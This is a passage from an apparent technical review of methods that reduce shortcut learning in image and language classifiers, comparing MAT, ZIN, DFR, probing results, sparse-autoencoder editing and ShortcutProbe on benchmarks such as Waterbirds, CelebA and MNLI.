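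In another test, they removed the majority examples of two known shortcuts from MNLI: entailments with high word overlap and contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. ERM then scored 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS, and InterpoLL scored 65.3% and 71.9%. The removal created new shortcuts, although it was meant to leave data without easy ones. For example, high overlap now rules out entailment, because every remaining pair with high overlap is a non-entailment. This would explain why ERM loses 26 points on MNLI and scores close to 50% on HANS, the score from always answering "not entailment". The test therefore doesn't show how InterpoLL performs without a dominant shortcut. Neither test included Minimax, Weak-learn, CNC or RNF.

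### Memorized and missing minorities

Even if a model learns the shortcut first, its errors disappear once it memorizes the exceptions. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, analyze this with inputs that have three parts:

$$x=(x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

The task feature $x_y$ depends on the class, and the shortcut $x_a$ matches the class in 90% of the training examples. The factor $\gamma$, set to 5 in the experiment, makes the shortcut larger and so faster to learn. The last part, $\epsilon$, is random noise that differs for every example, like the exact pattern of grass in a photograph.

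Without this noise, an ERM model first learned the shortcut, then had to use the task feature to fit the minority, and eventually classified new minority examples correctly. With the noise, the model could recognize each minority training example by its unique pattern. The training loss reached zero before the model had learned the task feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with a very weak penalty on the parameters and a growing number of examples $n$. The noise must have many more dimensions $d$ than $\ln n$, so that the patterns of different examples hardly overlap. The shortcut must also be strong enough:

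$$\gamma\gg\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$$

Here $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m$ is the number of majority examples. With 900 majority examples, 3,600 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma$ must be well above 2. Under these conditions, the model classifies every training example correctly but follows the shortcut on almost every new example.

Training errors then give no information about the minority, but errors on held-out examples identify it almost perfectly. Bayat and colleagues propose memorization-aware training (MAT), which uses this difference. MAT takes the held-out predictions of XRM's two networks, adjusts them to match how often each prediction is right, and adds their logarithms to the main model's logits. Weak-learn combines predictions in the same way, but in MAT each prediction comes from a network that wasn't trained on the example.

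Without any group labels, MAT's worst-group accuracy averages 79.8% on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments, compared with 64.0% for ERM and 80.5% for GroupDRO with group labels. MAT therefore closes 96% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO. It beats GroupDRO on the two image datasets but scores 68.1% on CivilComments, 5.7 points below GroupDRO.

Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much the prediction for each Waterbirds training image depended on that image being in the training set. Under ERM, this dependence was higher for minority images, a sign that the model had memorized more of them. Under MAT, it was lower overall and similar for both groups.

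Memorization can be harmless. In a separate regression experiment, a model fitted noisy training targets exactly by using a little of the example-specific noise, yet stayed close to the true curve on new inputs. This is another reason to doubt that having 5% of the labels wrong would ruin a classifier.

If the training data contain no minority examples, a model can't make errors on them. Weak-learn came close to this case in its test with an artificial prefix. The method failed as the prefix became almost always correct, which left few minority examples.

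### More than one shortcut

An auxiliary model's errors reveal only the shortcuts it has learned. Suppose 1,000 photographs have two shortcuts that are independent of each other, a background that matches the class in 95% of cases and a watermark that matches it in 90%:

| Shortcuts that match the class | Photographs | Total weight after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 855 | 855 |
| Background only | 95 | 95 |
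| Watermark only | 45 | 855 |
| Neither | 5 | 95 |

The errors of an auxiliary model that relies on the background identify the 50 photographs where the background is misleading. Multiplying their weight by 19 makes the background useless as a predictor, because it is now right for exactly half of the total weight. The watermark is still right for 90%, so the main model is more likely than before to learn it. The photographs in which only the watermark is misleading also have less influence on training, because their share of the weight falls from 9.5% to 5%.

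Li, Evtimov and colleagues named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), where they describe how mitigating one of several shortcuts amplifies others. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues cite a similar finding for natural language inference, where training against one bias can increase a model's reliance on others.

An auxiliary model can sometimes learn several shortcuts. TinyBERT, for example, learned both word overlap and negation on MNLI. The problem arises when one shortcut is so much easier that the auxiliary model doesn't learn the others. Testing only on HANS wouldn't reveal this, since HANS measures only reliance on word overlap.

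### What inputs and labels cannot reveal

Better auxiliary models can't remove every source of error, because the same data can arise in two ways that require opposite corrections. Suppose, using probabilities from Lin and colleagues, that we have 800 digits, 400 from each of two sources. Each digit has a shape and a color, and each feature suggests one of two labels. In case A, shape determines the label with 75% reliability in both sources, while color matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In case B, color determines the label with 85% reliability in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

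| Features that match the label | A, source 1 | A, source 2 | B, source 1 | B, source 2 | A, total | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 240 | 270 | 272 | 238 | 510 | 510 |
| Shape only | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 | 90 | 90 |
| Color only | 80 | 90 | 68 | 102 | 170 | 170 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 30 |

The two cases have identical totals, so an algorithm that receives only the inputs and labels must treat them the same way. Anyone who knows the sources can see that the stable feature is shape in case A and color in case B. If the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time in new data, a classifier that uses color alone scores 10% in case A and 85% in case B.

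Color is the better predictor in the training data, but it doesn't match the label in 120 of the 800 examples. In case A, these are the minority examples that a model should learn from, so a method that raises their weight helps. In case B, their labels deviate from the real rule by chance, much like labeling errors, so the same method does harm. The problem of mislabeled examples is thus one form of a more general limit on such methods.

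Lin and colleagues tested several methods on colored digits with these probabilities. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses source labels to search for features that support the same classifier in every source.

| Accuracy on new data (%) | Color is the shortcut | Shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, sources known | 66.4 | 84.7 |
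| ERM with the task feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL does well when color is the shortcut but fails when it isn't. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same pattern for XRM. Only IRM does well in both cases.

Lin and colleagues prove a general theorem about data pooled from several sources. They call the direct causes of the label its invariant features, $X_v$, and all other features spurious, $X_s$. If the spurious features carry some information about the label, there is always another pair $(X_v',X_s')$ that generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but in which $X_v'$ includes some features from $X_s$. More data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the whole distribution is known.

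Extra information can restore the distinction. ZIN, the method in the paper, uses an additional variable $Z$ for each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the data into groups. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division of the data based on $Z$. Lin and colleagues state two conditions:

- For every possible division, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once the task features are known, $Z$ says nothing more about the label.
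- For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division satisfies $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for a constant $C>0$. The relation between shortcut and label has to differ between groups.

Under a few technical assumptions, such as a sufficiently flexible model and features that each add some information, these conditions ensure that ZIN selects exactly the task features. Lin and colleagues also prove that ZIN can fail if either condition does not hold.

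In case A, the source of each digit meets both conditions. The uncertainty about the label given the shape is 0.811 bits whether or not the source is known. Given the color, it is 0.610 bits without the source and 0.595 bits with it. This small difference of about 0.014 bits identifies color as the shortcut.

A corollary shows that deriving $Z$ from the training examples themselves doesn't solve the problem. If $Z$ contains the label, the full example or the example's position in the dataset, some division violates the first condition. Lin and colleagues note that this covers EIIL, which assigns each example its own weight. The corollary is about ZIN's objective, so it doesn't prove that Minimax must fail. But Minimax also computes its weights from only the input and its label, so it too needs an additional assumption.

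In a test on CelebA, models had to recognize smiles, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN received other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one such annotation, the same as ERM's, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with the gender labels scored 75.0%. Enough imperfect information about how the data vary can therefore replace part of what group labels provide.

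### The assumption behind each method

Lin and colleagues argue that earlier methods succeed because they add assumptions, often without stating them. For JTT, LfF, EIIL and Weak-learn, they name the assumption that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the shortcut. The other three methods need something similar:

| Method | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | After a short ERM stage, most high losses belong to minority examples, and a small network can recognize these from averaged word vectors and the label | The high losses come from wrong labels, or the shortcut depends on word order |
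| Weak-learn | A small model can learn the shortcut but not the task | The small model is large enough to learn much of the task |
| CNC | A regularized ERM model predicts the shortcut feature instead of the class | The ERM model memorizes the minority or learns the task |
| RNF | Within each class, a deliberately biased model is more confident about one group than the other | Confidence depends more on the difficulty of single examples than on the group |

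These assumptions are plausible for the standard tests. Word overlap is easier to learn than syntax, and a background covers more of an image than a bird does. The researchers who built the tests also chose shortcuts they knew ordinary models would learn, so the assumptions may hold less well on a new dataset.

### Hard examples for large language models

Developers can often fine-tune closed-source language models on their own examples but can't change the loss or the features, so choosing the training examples is one of the few options left. Stacey and colleagues tested whether difficult examples make such models more robust. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs from SNLI and replaced up to 500 pairs in each of the three classes with examples chosen in various ways.

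The models were evaluated on six difficult inference test sets and five easier ones, none of which closely resembled the training data. For most methods of selecting examples, one researcher also checked the labels of 50 selected examples.

| Added examples | Difficult sets (%) | Easier sets (%) | Wrong labels among those checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4 |
| Random | 59.5 | 79.2 | – |
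| Misclassified by the fine-tuned model | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54 |
| Rated difficult by GPT-4o-mini | 60.5 | 79.9 | 16 |
| Most uncertain predictions | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24 |

Adding misclassified examples, the closest equivalent of JTT, doesn't help. The high share of wrong labels among these examples is to be expected with a strong model. If about 4% of SNLI labels are wrong and the fine-tuned model misclassifies about 7.5% of similar examples, wrong labels could account for half of its errors. These figures are rough, since the 4% represents only two examples out of 50 and the right label in language inference is often debatable. But they suggest that errors become a worse guide to the minority as models improve, because more of the remaining errors are due to wrong labels.

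Choosing uncertain examples avoids part of this problem. If an example is mislabeled and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1% and the correct answer 98%, the prediction's entropy is only about 0.11, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The example has a very high loss but ranks near the bottom by uncertainty. About a third of the selected examples were still the same under both criteria. Restricting the choice to uncertain examples that the model classified correctly did not improve results further.

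The improvement is small. Fine-tuning on SNLI lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the difficult sets from 64.8% to 59.6%, and choosing uncertain examples recovered 1.5 of those 5.1 points. The gain was statistically significant with 20 runs but not with five. The method also requires the model's output probabilities, which the researchers couldn't obtain for the study's two other closed-source models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R.

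The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of examples. DeBERTa-large, a BERT-family encoder model, scored 48.4% on the difficult sets after training on all of SNLI. The three closed-source models scored 59.5% to 65.9% after training on less than 2% of it. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoder models are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research, and cite the 2025 comparison by Korakakis and colleagues as recent work that still uses them.

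## Whether training changes the features or only the classifier

A model can become robust to a shortcut in two ways. Its encoder may stop representing the shortcut, or its final layer may give the shortcut little weight even though the encoder still represents it. In the two-dimensional example from the section on RNF, the retrained head gives gender no weight, although the features still contain it.

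How much group labels can add depends on whether the features need to change or only the classifier. If ERM's features already contain what the task requires, a developer only has to refit the final layer, which takes far fewer labels than training a whole network. If they don't, refitting can't help, and something has to guide the encoder's training.

### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, puts this to the test:

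1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to the features of these examples by logistic regression. An L1 penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different samples and average the weights.

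In the balanced sample, the background no longer predicts the class, so using it doesn't help the new layer classify images. Only the penalty strength needs tuning.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO | Share of the gap closed by DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 109 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 99 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 101 |

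DFR loses about four points of average accuracy on each of the two image datasets. It does clearly worse than GroupDRO only on MNLI.

The smallest group has 133 images in the Waterbirds validation set and 182 in CelebA's, so each fit uses 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. Selecting them requires group labels for the whole validation set, which has 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA. GroupDRO needs group labels for all the training images as well.

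CNC, which uses the same validation labels only for tuning, scores 4.4 points below DFR on Waterbirds and about the same as DFR on CelebA. The DFR paper recommends that developers who have such labels use them to fit the model, not only to tune it.

### What ERM learns about the task

DFR can work only if ERM learns the task in addition to the shortcut. The DFR paper tested this with ResNet-50 models on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A model trained on the standard data scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images but 93.7% on the grey-background images. A model trained without any minority images scored 38.4% and 94.0%. Training on balanced backgrounds raised the grey-background score only to 94.7%, so biased training data had hardly affected how well the models recognized birds.

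They also found that a model's logit for an image is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The final layer adds two almost separate signals, so it is easy to correct by changing its weights.

Training does make the features worse when the minority is very small. With a small network trained from scratch on colored digits like those in the CNC experiments, ERM scored 0.0% on the worst group. Refitting the last layer with DFR raised this to 80.4%, close to GroupDRO's score in the CNC experiments. But ERM reached 94.5% when color and class were unrelated, so refitting the last layer did not fully make up for the worse features.

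Refitting failed in a harder case, where each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The label depended on the photograph, but in training the digit always matched the label. With an easier lower picture, such as a coat or dress, a refitted layer could still classify it well.

However, high accuracy after refitting doesn't prove that ERM learned the task feature. A new final layer could also distinguish coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy using the features of a network trained only on the upper digits. The features of almost any trained image network contain some useful information.

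Pretraining has the same effect on a larger scale. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a general photograph collection, and refitted only its last layer on Waterbirds. It scored 88.2% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they trained the encoder on Waterbirds first. They therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On CelebA, training the encoder improved the result for every model they tried.

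### Does robust training improve the features?

Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer of models trained with GroupDRO and with class or group reweighting. If robust training produced better features, these models should still beat ERM after refitting.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| GroupDRO, with early stopping | 90.6 | 90.0 |

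GroupDRO's 21.8-point lead over ERM disappeared after the last layer was refitted. Across four image and two language datasets, no robust method then beat ERM by more than one or two points. The best GroupDRO models hardly improved when refitted, so their last layers were already close to optimal. The exception was a satellite image dataset, where the validation data came from later years than the training data and refitting helped the models adapt to the change.

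The same experiments help explain why robust methods depend so much on early stopping and regularization. GroupDRO models trained for too long did badly on the worst group but recovered after refitting, so the extra training had shifted weight to the shortcut without erasing the task features. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings before refitting and the highest after it. The strong penalties that Sagawa and colleagues needed for GroupDRO may therefore have acted mainly through the last layer.

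The choice of network mattered more than the training method. ConvNext, a newer image network pretrained on a larger dataset, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ERM and a refitted last layer.

All of this is possible even if the encoder's features still contain the shortcut. A linear classifier trained on the features of a Waterbirds ERM model could identify the background with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, and a second linear classifier could identify the bird about as accurately from the same features.

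Izmailov and colleagues did not test Minimax, Weak-learn, CNC or RNF. Their findings probably apply to Minimax and Weak-learn, which, like GroupDRO, change how much each example counts. RNF retrains only the classification head by design. CNC is most likely to differ, because its contrastive loss acts on the encoder. Refitting the last layers of a CNC model and an ERM model on the same balanced data would show whether it does, but neither this study nor the 2025 comparison includes that test.

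The 2025 comparison provides indirect evidence for language tasks. On HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS, DFR, which keeps ERM's features and refits only the last layer with group labels, does about as well as training the whole network with Minimax or CNC. InterpoLL's higher scores suggest that better features are possible, but nobody has refitted its last layer to check.

### Measuring how easily a shortcut can be extracted

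To find out what features contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from frozen features. A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because with enough training data it may find even a weakly encoded property. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, also takes into account how much data the probe needs. It measures how many bits it takes to send a list of labels to someone who already has the features. One version works as follows:

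1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at a cost of 1 bit for each yes-or-no label.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to send the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. Return to step 2 until all the labels have been sent.

If there are $n$ labels with $K$ possible values and the total cost is $L$ bits, then

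$$\text{compression}=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L}$$

Higher compression means that the property is easier to extract. Suppose there are 1,000 labels that record whether a sentence pair has high word overlap, and two encoders give these costs:

| Labels | Encoder A (bits) | Encoder B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 50 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 60 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 330 | 430 |
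| Compression | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The final probes are equally good, at 0.2 bits per label, but the probe for encoder A needs fewer examples to get there.

Korakakis and colleagues cite *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) for the finding that robust training can reinforce shortcut features inside a model. One might instead expect such training to lower the compression of a shortcut.

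To treat sentence pairs with high overlap more carefully, a model must first detect the overlap. Clark and colleagues found a clear example in a product of experts, where the main model learned to cancel the auxiliary model's prediction. It could only do so by representing the shortcut.

### Probing the four methods

Korakakis and colleagues probed models trained on MNLI for three shortcuts: word overlap, negation, and hypotheses that are a continuous stretch of the premise ("subsequence"). The table lists the compression for each shortcut, with accuracy on HANS for comparison.

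| Method | Word overlap | Subsequence | Negation | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
| GroupDRO | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 72.5 |
| PoE | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 69.7 |
| Conf-reg | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 71.9 |
| JTT | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 71.8 |
| DFR | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 72.3 |
| Minimax | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 72.4 |
| Weak-learn | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 71.8 |
| CNC | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
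| RNF | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 69.9 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75.6 |

Minimax and Weak-learn make word overlap easier to extract than ERM does. If each figure is an average over five runs, as elsewhere in the paper, both differences are larger than chance would explain. CNC's 2.8 is not distinguishable from ERM's 2.9, and GroupDRO and DFR also differ from ERM by no more than the variation between runs. The results for these three methods therefore don't support Korakakis and colleagues' conclusion that earlier methods make shortcuts easier to extract. The evidence for their claim that InterpoLL reduces shortcut features is also weak, because InterpoLL's figure is at most 0.2 below ERM's.

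The result for CNC differs from that of the original experiments on Waterbirds, where Zhang and colleagues estimated that CNC's features contained almost no information about the background. The two studies used different measures and kinds of data, so CNC may remove a shortcut from image features but not from those of language models.

Extractability does not predict robustness well. Minimax and CNC have the same accuracy on HANS, although compression for word overlap is 3.5 for Minimax and 2.8 for CNC. Conf-reg has the highest compression, but its accuracy is less than a point below GroupDRO's.

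The probing results are less reliable because the rows for PoE and JTT are identical, including the probe accuracies and every standard deviation. PoE combines the predictions of two models and JTT repeats misclassified examples, so twelve matching figures are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone probably copied one row over the other, and readers can't tell from the paper which is right.

The other concerns RNF, which freezes ERM's encoder, so its features should give the same results as ERM's. DFR also keeps ERM's encoder, and its compressions are all within 0.1 of ERM's. But RNF's are 0.4 to 1.3 higher, and the accuracy of the subsequence probe rises from 87.8% to 92.4%.

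One possible explanation is that the head can have several layers. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* used two in its main experiments. If Korakakis and colleagues treated the upper layers of BERT as part of the head and probed the output of the last one, training would have changed the features that the probe received. Alternatively, they may have updated the whole network by mistake. The 2025 paper doesn't describe its implementation of RNF or link to any code, so the cause is unknown. RNF's 3.3 for word overlap is therefore not good evidence about the original method.

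### Fifty labels and a sparse autoencoder

If the main problem is the weight the classifier gives to the shortcut, a few labels may be enough to fix it. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) do the reverse of DFR by leaving the final layer unchanged and removing the shortcut from the features it receives.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a feature vector into a longer one, with most entries close to zero, and then reconstructs the original. Single entries of the longer vector tend to correspond to single concepts, such as water, which the original features mix together. The method has three steps:

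1. Train the autoencoder on the features of the training images. This requires no labels.
2. On a few labeled images, measure how strongly each entry correlates with the presence of the shortcut.
3. For every new image, set the 1% of entries with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the features and pass them to the original final layer.

Ahsan and colleagues tested the method with two image networks on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin images. In ISIC, half the benign tumors appear with a colored bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The 50-label column in the table uses 25 labels from each of two groups in the same class, so the method can work without labeled examples of the other class. The other columns use 25 or 200 labels from each of the four groups.

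| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Autoencoder, 50 labels | Autoencoder, 100 labels | DFR, 100 labels | DFR, 800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 66.1 |

With ResNet-50, the autoencoder method does about as well with 50 labels as DFR does with 800. DFR has to fit about 2,000 weights, which is difficult with 100 examples, and on ISIC it falls below ERM. The autoencoder method only computes one correlation for each entry. With AlexNet, an older network, the autoencoder method falls well behind DFR on Waterbirds and extra labels help it little, possibly because AlexNet's features don't separate as neatly into bird and background.

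These comparisons are rough because the test sets have only 100 images per group, which gives an accuracy near 80% a standard error of about four points. DFR scores 83.4% here with 800 labels but 92.9% in its original paper, so the set-ups must differ in more than the number of labels.

### ShortcutProbe: refitting without group labels

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses no group labels, either to refit the last layer or to choose settings. It looks for whatever leads the model to give examples from different classes the same prediction. If an ERM model classifies a landbird over water as a waterbird, the image's features probably share something with those of real waterbirds, and that is likely to be the water.

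The method uses half of the validation set, with class labels only. It searches for a small number of directions in the feature space, the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each feature vector $v$ onto the space they span:

$$s=A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

Training adjusts $A$ so that the original final layer assigns $s$ to the class in question, for examples of that class and for examples of other classes that the model mistakes for it. A penalty keeps $s$ close to $v$.

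If the first of two coordinates represents the bird and the second the background, a waterbird over water is at (1, 1) and a landbird over water is at (−1, 1). An ERM classifier that adds the first coordinate to twice the second gives them logits of 3 and 1, so it classifies both as waterbirds. Keeping only the background coordinate gives both a logit of 2, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Keeping only the bird coordinate gives the landbird a logit of −1, which changes its prediction. The search therefore favors a direction close to the background coordinate.

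The next stage trains the final layer to minimize

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}$ is the loss on the original features and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}$ the loss on the projected ones. The layer has to classify the examples correctly while doing badly when it receives only the shortcut. (Zheng and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as controlling the influence of the shortcut term. As written, it multiplies the whole ratio, so it can't change where the minimum lies.)

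ShortcutProbe is compared with a version of DFR that balances classes instead of groups, and with AFR, which refits the last layer with extra weight on held-out examples with high loss.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR, class labels only | AFR | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
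| MNLI | 67.0 | 72.6 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 76.6 | 74.6 | 79.9 |

Zheng and colleagues also tried a random matrix $A$ on CheXpert. It still gave better results than having no shortcut term, so part of the gain doesn't depend on finding the shortcut. Refitting on held-out data matters more. On Waterbirds, refitting on the training images brought almost no improvement, because the model already classified most of them correctly and its errors provided little information.

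### How close few labels come to full labels

The next table compares these results with those of CNC and the fully labeled methods. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShortcutProbe | none | 90.8 | 83.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ResNet-50 | 50 | 81.8 | – |
| CNC | validation set, for tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 |
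| DFR | validation set, for fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 |

On Waterbirds, ShortcutProbe is within about two points of DFR with group labels and within one point of GroupDRO. But DFR with class labels alone does almost as well, because any method that refits its last layer on the validation images benefits from their balanced backgrounds.

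CelebA is a harder test because its validation set contains few blond men. On CelebA, DFR scores 72.2% with class labels and 88.3% with group labels, a difference of 16.1 points. ShortcutProbe recovers 11.2 of those points, about 70%.
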